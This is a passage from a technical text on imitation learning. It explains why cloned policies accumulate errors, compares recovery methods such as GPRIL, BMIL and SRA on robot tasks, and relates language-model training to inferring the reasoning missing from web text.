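Counting exact agreement works for a choice between left and right but not for motor torques, since a learned torque of 0.731 will hardly ever equal the demonstrator's 0.730. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie's *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) illustrates this with a learner estimating a smooth function from $n$ perfect samples. Its typical error can be as small as $1/n$, yet in the worst case it has no chance of matching the function exactly at a new point. By the measure that Foster and colleagues use, such a learner makes a mistake at every step, so their guarantee no longer limits the loss and leaves open whether small inaccuracies stay small.

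They may not, even in a machine that settles down when left alone. The core of Simchowitz and colleagues' proof is a pair of systems that look the same in every demonstration. In a version with round numbers, $x$ is how far a robot has drifted off its line, $y$ is another part of its state, and $u$ and $v$ are its controls. The learner doesn't know which system it has:

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, \qquad y' = -0.3x + 0.6y + v$$

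$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.95x + 0.3y + u, \qquad y' = 0.6y + v$$

Both systems return to rest when the controls are zero. The demonstrator sets $u$ to $-1.2x - 0.3y$ in system A and to $0.95x - 0.3y$ in system B, which removes any drift in one step. But her demonstrations contain no drift, so they show only the term that the two policies share, $-0.3y$.

A learner that copies this part must still respond to drift, for example with $u = ax - 0.3y$. Each step then multiplies the drift by $1.2 + a$ in system A and by $-0.95 + a$ in system B. The drift shrinks only if $a$ is between −2.2 and −0.2 in A, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in B. No value satisfies both. The best compromise, −0.125, lets the drift grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or nearly 1,400-fold over 100 steps. Ignoring drift fails in system A because the influence of $y$ limited the drift there, and copying the demonstrator cancels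 that influence.

The full construction adds a curved piece of policy that the learner can only approximate, which causes the first small drift. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on such problems the learner's error when it acts can exceed the error achievable on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$, up to a cap, where $T$ is the number of steps. $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result covers policies that are smooth, react only to the current state and are equally random in every state, which describes many ordinary cloned networks.

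It also covers inverse reinforcement learning that uses only the recorded demonstrations, so inferring a goal does not by itself protect the learner from growing errors. In the example, knowing whether the robot is A or B would help, because the learner could then choose a response that makes the drift shrink. RLSP assumes this knowledge, and GAIL can get it by acting in the environment.

Better demonstrations can help too. If the demonstrator's states are spread out enough, for instance because somebody added noise to her controls, the data include her responses to drift. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the errors of plain cloning then compound only to a limited extent, provided that her policy keeps the system stable. If the system is unstable without her control and the data lack this spread, the error can grow exponentially for every method that learns from the demonstrations alone.

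Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. Within a chunk the robot can't respond badly to drift, so in a system that settles down by itself the drift shrinks. Simchowitz and colleagues tried this on their difficult system. A plain cloned network drifted further and further, and its drift got worse during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. In the long run, random actions did better than every learned policy, which shows how harmful a nearly correct copy can be.

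| Result | What it assumes | How the loss can grow with the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, cloning | A fixed error rate in the demonstrator's states; mistakes may be permanent | Quadratically |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | The demonstrator labels states that the learner reaches; one mistake costs at most $u$ | Linearly, if $u$ stays small |
| Foster and colleagues, cloning | A fixed number of demonstrations; a predictable demonstrator whom the learner can match exactly; one rule for all steps | Not at all if the total reward is fixed, linearly if every step adds reward |
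| Simchowitz and colleagues, any method without interaction | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, narrow demonstrations, a simple policy | Exponentially, up to a cap |

These results are compatible because they hold different things fixed and measure mistakes differently. Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate, while Foster and colleagues ask what error rate a given number of demonstrations would produce. Simchowitz and colleagues consider the size of errors, because their frequency is uninformative when actions are continuous. Their result also describes a worst case, whereas cloning's losses on Walker2d, which has continuous actions, stayed flat as the horizon grew. It is hard to tell whether a new robot will resemble the worst case or Walker2d without running it.

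### Cues that accompany an action

The calculations so far treat mistakes as random. A cloned policy can also make systematic mistakes, because it has learned to respond to something that accompanies Alice's action but doesn't cause it. Researchers call this causal confusion, after a 2019 paper by de Haan and others.

A cloned policy can learn to predict Alice's next step from her previous one. In a walk of 100 steps with two changes of direction, the rule "repeat the last step" predicts 97 of the last 99 steps correctly, or 98%. But a robot that follows this rule never turns, so if its first step is towards the vase, it walks straight into it. A learner that couldn't see the previous step would have had to use the position of the vase, so extra information can make a cloned policy worse.

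More demonstrations should eventually show that this rule is wrong, since it fails at least once on every walk that includes a turn. But they can't rule out a cue that matches Alice's behaviour in every demonstration. Suppose Alice switches on the hall lamp whenever the vase is out, so the lamp is on in every recorded detour and off in every straight walk. "Go round when the lamp is on" and "go round when the vase is in the way" then fit the data equally well, and the learner may end up with either. If it learns the lamp rule, it will fail to go round the vase the first time somebody puts the vase out and leaves the lamp off.

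DAgger can separate the two rules if the robot heads for the vase in the dark during training. Alice then labels that state with a sidestep, so the lamp no longer predicts her action. Inferring a goal can go wrong in a similar way, as it did in the vase room, where RLSP inferred a liking for carpets.

### Does an inferred goal transfer better?

People often justify inferring a goal by saying that it will still apply when the surroundings change. The six-step walk to the purple door is an example. The robot in the first column of results repeats Alice's detour. The other two robots plan with a weight of +1 for the door. For a broken vase, one uses the correct weight of −0.5 and the other uses −0.16, which the learner inferred when it wasn't sure where Alice had started. All the scores use Alice's true weights.

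| Where the vase is | Cloned detour | Planner, vase weight −0.5 | Planner, vase weight −0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the straight route, as in the demonstration | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| In another room | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| On the third square of the detour | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both planners do better than the clone when the vase moves. But when nothing changes, the clone outperforms the planner with the weak weight, which walks through the vase because its expected score is 3.04 for the straight route and only 2 for the detour. Copying the detour protects the vase even if the learner has not inferred that the vase matters. The clone's failures in the other two rooms also depend on the data. If Alice had demonstrated with the vase in many different places, a cloned policy could have learned to go round it wherever it stood.

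The table illustrates the argument but isn't evidence that real systems behave this way. Burnwal and colleagues make a similar argument about robots with different dynamics. A worn part, a low battery, a heavier load or a slippery floor can make the same action have different effects, even on two robots of the same make. Methods that match only how often the demonstrator visits each state can tolerate such differences. They don't have to infer a reusable goal, though, so the argument is mainly against copying actions.

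The tests of Deep RLSP can't settle the question. Lindner and Shah didn't compare the method with cloning, which would have had no actions to copy, and their learner had the same body as the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon did compare GAIL with cloning, but only in the environments the demonstrations came from.

*A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions* (Balim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a policy together with networks that predict where its actions will lead over the next several steps. Training penalises predictions that depart from the demonstration or violate the system's dynamics, so those dynamics must be known. In simulated tests, the method outperformed behaviour cloning and handled noisy measurements and unfamiliar states better.

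Balim and colleagues' theoretical comparison is narrower, covering only linear systems and one-step predictions. In this setting, their error bound is guaranteed to have a smaller expected noise term than the one for cloning only if the noise in the measured states is small enough relative to the noise in the recorded actions. Their method never infers a goal, so a model of the dynamics alone can provide at least some of the robustness that people hope to get from inferring goals.

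*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing actions. Its learner receives as little as one demonstrated episode, with states only. It first uses a small set of random movements to learn a distance measure that reflects which states the robot can reach from which others. If a wall separates the robot from the purple door, the robot may be close to the door in centimetres but far from it by this measure. The learner then practises in the environment and earns reward when its movements resemble the demonstrator's by this measure. Yang and colleagues report that it matches the demonstrator's performance on simulated robots. Practice can thus make up for missing actions, but the robots were scored in the same environment where they practised, so this doesn't test transfer either.

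A direct test would be to give a cloner and a goal-inferring learner the same demonstrations, then change one thing at a time, such as the vase's position or the friction of the floor. The test would also need to control for practice, because if only the goal-inferring robot trains in the changed room, it could score better because of the extra experience rather than because it inferred the goal. The cloner should be tested with demonstrations from several layouts as well as from one, because varied data is the easiest way for it to learn what Alice was avoiding.

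## Learning how to return to demonstrated states

In the 100-step example, a robot that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never recovers spends about 37 steps off course. Now suppose that each step off course has a 50% chance of taking it back to a state that Alice demonstrated. If $p_t$ is the probability that the robot is off course after $t$ steps, and it starts on course, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t + 0.01\,(1-p_t)$$

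This probability levels off just below 2%, and the expected loss over the whole task is about 2 steps.

| Chance of return per step off course | Steps lost in 100 | Steps lost in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 114 |
| 1% | 29 | 76 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 17 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.9 |

With a decent chance of return, doubling the length of the task only doubles the loss. Adding recovery can also reduce the loss more than improving accuracy does. Halving the error rate to 0.5% without any recovery still leaves a loss of about 22 steps, while a 10% chance of return at the original 1% error rate leaves a loss of 8.

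Alice could teach the robot to return by labelling the states it strays into, as in DAgger. Several methods try to learn how to return without these labels. They start from the states she demonstrated and, like RLSP, work out what could have come before, but they use the result to train a policy rather than to infer a reward function.

### Making the demonstrated states more likely

Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy to make Alice's actions probable in the states where she took them. Schroecker and Isbell (2017), in *State Aware Imitation Learning*, proposed that the policy should also make those states probable, which keeps the robot near states for which it has demonstrations.

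Let $d(s)$ be the long-run probability of a state, meaning the share of its time that the robot would spend there if it followed its policy indefinitely, starting again whenever the task ends. For each demonstrated state $\bar s$ and action $\bar a$, the learner tries to increase

$$\ln \pi(\bar a \mid \bar s) + \ln d(\bar s)$$

The first term is ordinary cloning. The second is harder, because it depends on where all the robot's actions lead and the learner doesn't know the dynamics. But a robot that is in $\bar s$ now must have been in some state $s$ one step ago and taken an action $a$ that led to $\bar s$:

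$$d(\bar s) = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\mathcal{T}(\bar s \mid s,a)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to the policy's parameters and dividing by $d(\bar s)$ gives

$$\nabla \ln d(\bar s) = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a \mid \bar s)\,\big(\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \nabla \ln d(s)\big)$$

Here $q(s,a \mid \bar s)$ is the probability that the robot was just in state $s$ and took action $a$, given that it is now in $\bar s$. The learner can estimate this probability from the robot's own practice runs.

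Schroecker and Isbell's algorithm, SAIL, trains a network to satisfy this equation. Whenever the robot moves from one state to the next, SAIL shifts the network's output for the new state towards its output for the old state plus $\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. They tested SAIL on a racetrack with 7,425 combinations of position and velocity, where the chance of failure rose from 10% to 80% at top speed. The cloned policy copied 100 demonstrated episodes and acted at random everywhere else. Practice with SAIL roughly doubled the policy's advantage over chance in choosing the best action. An inverse reinforcement learning method they compared it with tended to find shortcuts off the track.

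Another experiment used a two-legged walker with random disturbances to its joints. The only demonstration was one successful crossing of a plain. It came from a policy that had trained without the disturbances and often fell when they were present. A cloned policy crossed 67% of the time, and SAIL raised this to 93.8%.

The drawback is that the network has to output a gradient with one number for every parameter of the policy. Even for the small walker policy, with 100 hidden units, that is about 2,900 numbers for each state.

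### Sampling the learner's possible pasts

Schroecker, Vecerik and Scholz (2019), in *Generative Predecessor Models for Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning*, avoid representing the gradient at all. Their method, GPRIL, starts from the same equation. The unknown $\nabla \ln d$ appears on both sides, so one can substitute the equation into its own last term again and again. Each substitution goes one step further into the past:

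$$\nabla \ln d(\bar s) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{q_j}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $q_j$ is the distribution of the robot's state and action $j+1$ steps before it reached $\bar s$. The leftover term vanishes, because where the robot is now says almost nothing about where it was in the distant past, and the average of $\nabla \ln d$ over all the places it could have been is zero.

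For the same reason, early decisions contribute little to the sum except noise. Schroecker and colleagues therefore multiply each term by $\gamma^j$, with $\gamma$ below 1. This turns the infinite sum into an average over a single distribution, the discounted predecessor distribution:

$$B(s,a \mid \bar s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j\, q_j(s,a \mid \bar s)$$

The gradient is then approximately proportional to the average of $\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ over samples from $B$. That is exactly the gradient for cloning the sampled pairs. The full update adds them to the demonstrations:

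$$\beta_\pi\, \nabla \ln \pi(\bar a \mid \bar s) + \beta_d\, \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Setting $\beta_d$ to 0 gives plain behaviour cloning. If $\beta_\pi$ is 0, the method doesn't use the demonstrated actions, so it also works when they weren't recorded.

If the robot with a 1% error rate returns with probability $\rho = 0.1$ per step, then in the long run it spends $\rho/(\rho+0.01)$ of its time on course, or 91%. With $\rho$ as the policy's only adjustable parameter, the derivative of the logarithm of this share is 0.909. The predecessor sum gives the same number from samples of the past. When the robot is on course, there is a 1% chance that it returned on the last step, and each return contributes $1/\rho = 10$, so the first term is 0.1. The second term is 0.089, slightly less because some of the earlier steps were failures to return. Every later term is 0.89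 times the one before, and the total is 0.909. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the total falls to 0.50. The discount nearly halves the gradient, but following the gradient still makes the robot more likely to return.

The robot can improve by imitating its own actions because it imitates only those that brought it back on course. When it is off course, it takes the step back only one time in ten, but it took that step every time it was back on course one step later. Cloning those occasions raises $\rho$, so the next round of practice contains more of them.

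### Why it jumps several steps at once

To train the predecessor model, the learner picks a random moment and a later one from the same recorded practice run. A generative network learns to produce the earlier state given the later one, and a second network produces the action given both. The learner then feeds these networks Alice's states in place of the later states.

The gap between the two moments is random and averages ten steps when $\gamma = 0.9$, the value Schroecker and colleagues used in simulation. One sample in ten goes back a single step, and about one in eight goes back more than 20.

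A one-step backward model applied repeatedly, as in Deep RLSP, would have accumulated errors. A model that jumps directly to an earlier state makes only one prediction, however far back it goes. It doesn't produce a path between the two states, but cloning only requires an action for the earlier state. After the robot takes that action, the policy chooses the next one based on the new state.

Long jumps also teach the robot to recover from further away, but an action taken long before the robot returned may have had little to do with its return. If the robot wandered for 30 steps before it happened to return, a sample from the start of that walk will teach it a more or less random action. Schroecker and colleagues show that $\gamma$ plays the same role as the discount in reinforcement learning. A low value favours policies that return quickly over policies that accurately match the demonstrator's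 long-run behaviour.

### Whose past the method models

Deep RLSP and GPRIL both work backwards from an observed state, but they model the past behavior of different agents. In Deep RLSP, the policy used in the backward simulation represents Alice, and the learner adjusts her supposed goal until the simulated past is plausible. GPRIL uses the robot's own policy, so its predecessor distribution describes how the robot could have reached the state Alice was in. That distribution would be the same if Alice had reached the state by accident.

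GPRIL therefore doesn't assume anything about Alice's rationality, her horizon or where she started. If she strides across the room and the robot shuffles, the robot learns to shuffle to the places she visited, provided it can reach comparable states.

Because GPRIL ignores Alice's reasons for acting, it also can't infer what she cared about. According to *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), following this gradient for one state teaches the agent to reach that state, and is equivalent to rewarding it for being there. Schroecker and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrated state-action pairs. So although GPRIL never represents a reward function, its updates match those for a reward that is positive at the demonstrations and zero everywhere else. Lindner and Shah deliberately kept Deep RLSP from inferring such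 a reward, because it gives no guidance in a new room. If the only demonstration were Alice's room as she left it, GPRIL would train the robot to recreate that exact room, including the crumbs.

Matching states can also leave the behaviour ambiguous. A person who walks clockwise round a table spends as much time at each spot as one who walks anticlockwise. Adding velocities to the state removes this ambiguity, and GPRIL's first test included them.

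### Clips and pegs

In that test, a simulated robot arm had to flex an elastic clip and push it into a plug whose angle varied between attempts by up to 0.8 radians (46 degrees) either way around one axis. Schroecker and colleagues compared GPRIL with behaviour cloning and with GAIL, the adversarial method, over eight training runs, each judged by 100 attempts. GPRIL had the highest median success rate, followed by GAIL and then cloning. GPRIL's policies were more likely than GAIL's to try again when the clip slid past the insertion point, which is the kind of recovery the method should produce. GPRIL and GAIL did only slightly worse without the demonstrated actions.

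GPRIL also needed several orders of magnitude less practice than GAIL. Schroecker and colleagues searched for good GAIL settings, and they report that smaller batches or faster learning could have slightly reduced the practice GAIL needed but made training less stable. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The second task was to insert a peg into a hole, again at varying angles, with 25 demonstrations. The learner saw every state in each demonstration in one version, every tenth state in another, and only the final state in the last. GPRIL reached similar success rates in all three. GAIL did too in the first two, but with 25 final states its training became unstable and its average success rate was low. Schroecker and colleagues suspect its discriminator memorised the few examples.

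With final states alone, GPRIL also learned to insert the peg significantly faster. Training on full demonstrations steers the robot towards every place the demonstrator passed through, including detours, while training on final states leaves it free to find its own route. Learning this from 25 snapshots is impressive, but the task is much easier than the problem RLSP is meant to solve. The state covers little besides the robot and the hole, and every demonstration ends in success, so it is right to treat the final state as a target.

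The last test used a physical robot, which had to insert a peg into a hole. A person gave 20 demonstrations by moving the arm by hand, which records states but no actions. The robot then practised for 2,000 attempts. Practice and training together took 18.5 hours with the hole fixed and 16.5 hours with its angle varying by up to 0.1 radians, although good policies appeared well before the end. GPRIL learned to insert the peg in both versions, including at angles it had not seen.

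However, Schroecker and colleagues report only the best training run. They explain that results varied a lot for reasons outside the robot's control, such as a mount that sometimes gave the wrong angle after the robot bumped it. They ran no other method on the physical robot. The test shows that GPRIL can work outside a simulator, but not how reliably it does, which matters to anyone who wants to use it.

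### Imagining ways back from the demonstrations alone

Two thousand attempts are affordable with a peg. Park and Wong (2022), in *Robust Imitation of a Few Demonstrations with a Backwards Model*, consider a robot that can't practise at all. Their method, BMIL, learns from the same recorded states and actions as behaviour cloning:

1. The learner trains a backward model on the demonstrations, with one network for actions and one for previous states, as in Deep RLSP.
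2. Starting from every demonstrated state, it simulates several short paths backwards. It makes the first action on each path more random than the model suggests, and leaves the rest alone.
3. It trains the policy by cloning on a mixture of real demonstrations and imagined paths, then repeats the process.

The learner needs the extra randomness because the backward model would otherwise only retrace Alice's steps. Suppose she walks down a corridor in steps of length 1, wobbling up to 0.1 to either side. For one of her positions, the learner draws an unusual preceding action, such as a step forwards and 0.5 to the left. To reach her position with that action, the robot must have started one step back and 0.5 to the right. The learner adds this starting position and action to its training data, so a robot that later drifts to the right has an example of how to get back.

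This relies on the wobble in Alice's path, because if she had walked in a perfectly straight line, the demonstrations would contain no information about what a sideways action does, and the backward model's predictions about it would have no data behind them. Simchowitz and colleagues' result about exponentially growing errors applies here too, because it covers methods that learn only from recorded demonstrations. Imagined data can't supply information about the dynamics that the demonstrations lack, but it can add an assumption, built into the network, that small unfamiliar actions have effects similar to familiar ones.

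Park and Wong used short paths of one step for pushing an object, up to three for picking one up, and up to ten for the other tasks. They drew between 50% and 95% of each training batch from the real demonstrations. The demonstrations for each task all started from nearly the same state, but Park and Wong tested the policies from many other starting states. They compared BMIL with cloning and with VINS, which learns to assign lower values to states further from the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent.

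| Task | Cloning, new starts | VINS, new starts | BMIL, new starts | Cloning, original start | BMIL, original start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, push (5 demonstrations) | 12.1 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Arm, pick and place (10) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 17.5 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Point in U-shaped maze (20) | 49.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Point in maze of rooms (20) | 36.8 | 17.3 | 38.6 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
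| Point in maze of corridors (20) | 33.7 | 37.7 | 38.9 | 87.2 | 90.6 |
| Ant in U-shaped maze (20) | 63.0 | 44.7 | 64.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Ant in maze of rooms (20) | 33.2 | 30.2 | 29.1 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Ant in maze of corridors (20) | 21.7 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| Hand, move a ball (20) | 7.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 100 | 100 |

The best result was on picking and placing, where BMIL succeeded about four times as often as cloning but still failed more than four times in five. By the 95% confidence intervals, when starting from new states, BMIL clearly beat cloning on four tasks and clearly lost on two. Both losses were with the ant, a four-legged robot with far more joints to control than the point. The other three tasks showed no clear difference.

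Two further checks make the gain on the arm tasks more convincing. Park and Wong gave cloning up to 20 times as many training steps, which didn't help, so BMIL's advantage doesn't come from its extra computation. They also replaced the backward model with a forward one that started at the same demonstrated states, and success on picking and placing stayed at 4.1%. This makes sense because a forward simulation labels each imagined state with the action the current policy would already take there, whereas a path that ends in a demonstrated state contains an action useful for getting back.

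Starting the robot somewhere new only approximates a mistake in the middle of a task. The tests show how far the robot can be from the demonstrations and still succeed, but they don't measure the probability that it returns to them after an ordinary mistake, which the 100-step calculation requires.

### Using records of other behaviour

Demonstrations are scarce, but a robot's owner may have many recordings of it doing other tasks. *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trains its backward model on both kinds of data. A recording of the robot going to the kitchen is a poor example of how to reach the purple door, but the model can still learn from it what happens when the robot turns left.

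Their method, SRA, simulates five steps backwards at a time. In mazes it chooses the backward actions completely at random, to cover as many states as possible. For walking and running robots it draws them from a network that has learned which actions are usual. At first, the paths end in demonstrated states. As training continues, SRA also lets them end in other states where the policy has become as confident as on the demonstrations, which expands the region from which the policy can return to demonstrated states. It then samples most often from the simulated states where the policy is least confident.

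Cloning these paths directly would copy the many slow routes back that random actions produce. SRA instead gives each demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every other step 0, and trains the policy with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without further practice. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a route that reaches the demonstrations in two steps is worth 0.81 of their value, while a five-step route is worth 0.59, so the policy learns the shorter one. SRA's reward function is simply assigned to the demonstrations, without inferring what Alice wanted.

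Shao and colleagues used five demonstrations per task. In the results below, a random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100, though a learner can score above 100. The second column of scores comes from using the same recordings, rewards and learning algorithm as SRA, but without imagined paths. In the third column, the imagined paths end only in demonstrated states throughout training.

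| Task | Cloning | No imagined paths | Fixed imagined paths | Full SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 100 | 64.9 | 143 | 155 |
| Medium maze | 44.6 | 83.0 | 110 | 147 |
| Large maze | 15.5 | 108 | 92.0 | 150 |
| Hopper | 72.9 | 59.5 | 69.2 | 90.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.3 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 43.7 |
| Walker | 99.1 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 101 |
| Ant | 51.3 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 88.9 |

In the large maze, most of the improvement over cloning came from the additional recordings and the reinforcement learning, which together raised the score from 15.5 to 108. Imagined paths that always ended in demonstrated states added nothing, although the margins of error are wide. The score rose to 150 only when the targets spread outwards. On the half-cheetah, the ant and the walker, imagined paths made hardly any difference.

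SRA scored highest in all six mazes and in four of the eight locomotion settings that Shao and colleagues tested. They attribute its better results in mazes to the many states there that no demonstration covers. They also added SRA to each of four offline learning algorithms on the seven tasks in the table, which raised the score in 24 of the 28 cases. But with one algorithm, TD3BC, adding the imagined paths cut the half-cheetah's score from 43.2 to 1.3.

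### Looking for the way back by simulating forwards

*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) aims at the same kind of recovery without a backward model. The robot can practise only a little, so the method has it practise in unfamiliar states where the learned model is uncertain but from which the robot can still return.

The learner trains two policies. The main policy does the task and avoids states where several copies of the forward model disagree. The explorer seeks out those states, and its bonus for reaching them grows with how well the main policy can get back to demonstrated states. To estimate this, the learner simulates the explorer's path, then switches to the main policy for five more simulated steps. A discriminator like GAIL's rates how closely each step resembles the demonstrations. The learner compares the best of the last three ratings with the main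 policy's usual rating. If the two are equal, the explorer gets half of the maximum bonus, and if the rating falls short by 0.1, it gets about 12%. In a 500-step practice run, the explorer controls 150 steps, in short bursts.

Chen and colleagues compared this method, RECON, with CMIL, which has the same cautious main policy but no explorer. RECON raised the success rate from 41.3% to 100% in a point maze and from 30% to 70% on closing a tap, but lowered it from 75% to 70% on pressing a handle. They also tested the policies under disturbances that had not occurred in training, which comes closer to measuring recovery than a new starting position does. When they delayed the robot's actions, RECON succeeded on the tap 85% of the time, compared with 5% for CMIL. But when they applied sudden pushes or altered the dynamics, RECON did worse than CMIL on hammering (3.9% compared with 10%) and on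 opening a drawer (92.6% compared with 100%). Each figure is an average over only three training runs.

### Mistakes with no way back

None of this helps after a mistake the robot can't undo, such as breaking the vase. Park and Wong assume the robot can always get back to the demonstrations, and exclude states from which it can't. Suppose one mistake in ten is permanent and the robot recovers from the others with probability 0.5 per step. In the 100-step task, the expected loss rises from about 2 steps to 6.5, of which the permanent mistakes cause 4.8.

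Recovery training may still prevent some permanent mistakes, because the robot often makes a reversible one first. For example, a robot that has drifted off course might be three steps from hitting a vase unless it returns. If it has a 10% chance of returning at each step, it hits the vase 73% of the time. If it has a 50% chance, it hits the vase 12.5% of the time. If the vase is right next to the path, the robot has no time to recover, so the training makes no difference.

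Every path that a backward model simulates ends in a demonstrated state, so if Alice's vase was always intact, an accurate model will never produce a path that includes a broken one. The training data therefore contains no examples of states from which the policy cannot return. The policy may learn a route that passes within a centimetre of the vase, because nothing goes wrong on that route in the simulated data. Park and Wong suggest discarding paths that contain unsafe states or building a measure of safety into the model, but both would require someone to specify what is unsafe.

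Practice gives GPRIL some protection against breaking the vase. Runs in which the robot breaks it don't lead back to Alice's states, so they supply fewer samples, and over time the policy shifts towards actions that do lead back, though the robot has to break some vases to learn this. RECON's forward check is more direct. If its model predicts that the robot can't get back from a state, the explorer gets almost no bonus for going there. This only works if the model predicts that breakage is permanent, which it may not do before the robot has broken anything.

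### Paths that couldn't happen

Imagined paths can also be physically impossible. If Alice walks beside a wall, a backward model may generate a previous step in which the robot came through the wall. A policy trained on that step learns to walk into it from the next room. A cloned policy with no examples from that room might have found the door by luck, but a policy trained on the imagined data could have no chance of returning.

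Park and Wong suggest that the imagined paths don't have to be accurate, only plausible and pointed in roughly the right direction. Their results on the arm partly support this. In open space, a model that is slightly wrong about how far the robot moves will still send it the right way, and the policy can correct itself on the next step. But near walls and other contacts, a small error in position can reverse the correct direction. In the U-shaped maze, training on imagined paths reduced the point robot's success rate from 95.7% to 71.6% when it began at its original starting position. Park and Wong don't trace the cause, but the drop shows that imagined data can damage behaviour that cloning had already learned.

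Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because an impossible path is often the shortest one. If the path around the wall takes five steps and the imagined path through it takes two, SRA gives a higher reward for walking into the wall (0.81 versus 0.59). Shao and colleagues' strong maze results suggest that this happened too rarely to matter much there, probably because their backward model was trained on many recordings of robots moving in the same maze. BMIL has only the demonstrations, and nobody walks into a wall in those.

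A round-trip check like Scheinker's could catch some of these errors. GPRIL's learner could test the action by having the robot try it. BMIL's forward model would have to be trained on the same few demonstrations as its backward model, so it might have the same errors, and a wrong path could pass the check.

### Returning to a bad demonstration

All these methods treat a demonstrated state as a good place to be, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose Alice breaks the vase in one of ten demonstrations. A learner that models her as Boltzmann-rational can explain this as a mistake. GPRIL and BMIL would draw about a tenth of their target states from that demonstration and train the robot to reach them from surrounding states, so the better the method works, the more reliably the robot repeats Alice's accident.

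Smaller flaws have similar effects. If Alice hesitates in the hall for 20 of the 100 recorded steps, a fifth of the samples train the robot to get to the hall. If she wanders into a dead end and back out, the robot learns to return to the dead end whenever it strays nearby.

The demonstrator doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as the recorded attempts are good. In Schroecker and Isbell's test with the walker, the policy that supplied the demonstration was prone to falling, but they gave the learner a crossing in which the policy happened to stay upright. Park and Wong likewise assume that every demonstration reaches the goal. SRA can also use clumsy or irrelevant recordings, since it gives them no reward and learns from them only how the world works, but someone has to separate them from the good demonstrations first. These methods can't do that sorting if they have only a recording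 of what Alice did and don't know whether she was pleased with the result.

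## Reconstructing the reasoning behind a written text

Suppose Alice posts a puzzle on her website: find the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35. She prints the answer, 324, underneath. She must have worked it out, but the page doesn't show how, just as her room didn't show which way she had walked.

A language model learns from pages like this by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so errors can compound when the model continues its own output. Alice's page is also hard to learn from because it leaves out the steps that would make 324 easy to predict. If it explained that $(n+1)^2 - n^2 = 2n+1$, so that $n$ is 17 and the larger square is $18^2$, each token would follow fairly naturally from the ones before. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025),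 in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process, and suggest that this may be why language models need so much of it. They and others generate the missing reasoning and train on it together with the text.

### Averaging over possible reasoning

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the reasoning as a hidden variable. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of the answer is a sum over everything the model might have written in between:

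$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Differentiating the logarithm works as it did for the sum over Alice's hidden trajectories:

$$\nabla \ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y)\, \nabla \ln p(z, y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the gradient for ordinary next-token training on the reasoning followed by the answer. The learner averages this gradient over all the reasoning that could have produced the answer, giving more weight to more probable reasoning.

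Suppose a model works through the algebra 20% of the time and then gets 324 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it guesses, and gets 324 with probability 0.1. It is right 26% of the time, and in 69% of those cases it used the algebra. The gradient for the log-odds of using algebra is therefore $0.69 - 0.20 = +0.49$, so training makes algebra more likely even though Alice's page contains none.

The gradient here adjusts the language model itself, whereas RLSP's adjusts the reward weights that the learner attributes to Alice. The average covers reasoning that the language model might have produced. In that respect the method is closer to GPRIL, which modelled the robot's own routes to the places Alice visited. The learner never infers a goal for Alice.

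Nobody can list every possible piece of reasoning, so Phan and colleagues draw samples. Their algorithm, TRICE, stores one piece of reasoning for each question, initially from a model that may see the answer as a hint. It then repeatedly samples new reasoning without the hint, replaces the stored version whenever the new one leads to the right answer, and trains on the stored reasoning. In the example, a replacement takes about four attempts on average (1/0.26). Hard questions take more attempts, but the number falls as the model improves.

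Another option is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes these steps for this problem. The first samples reasoning given the question and answer, and the second trains the model to make that reasoning and the answer more probable. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) explains that taking a gradient step each time is equivalent to following the gradient above.

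### Adding thoughts to web pages

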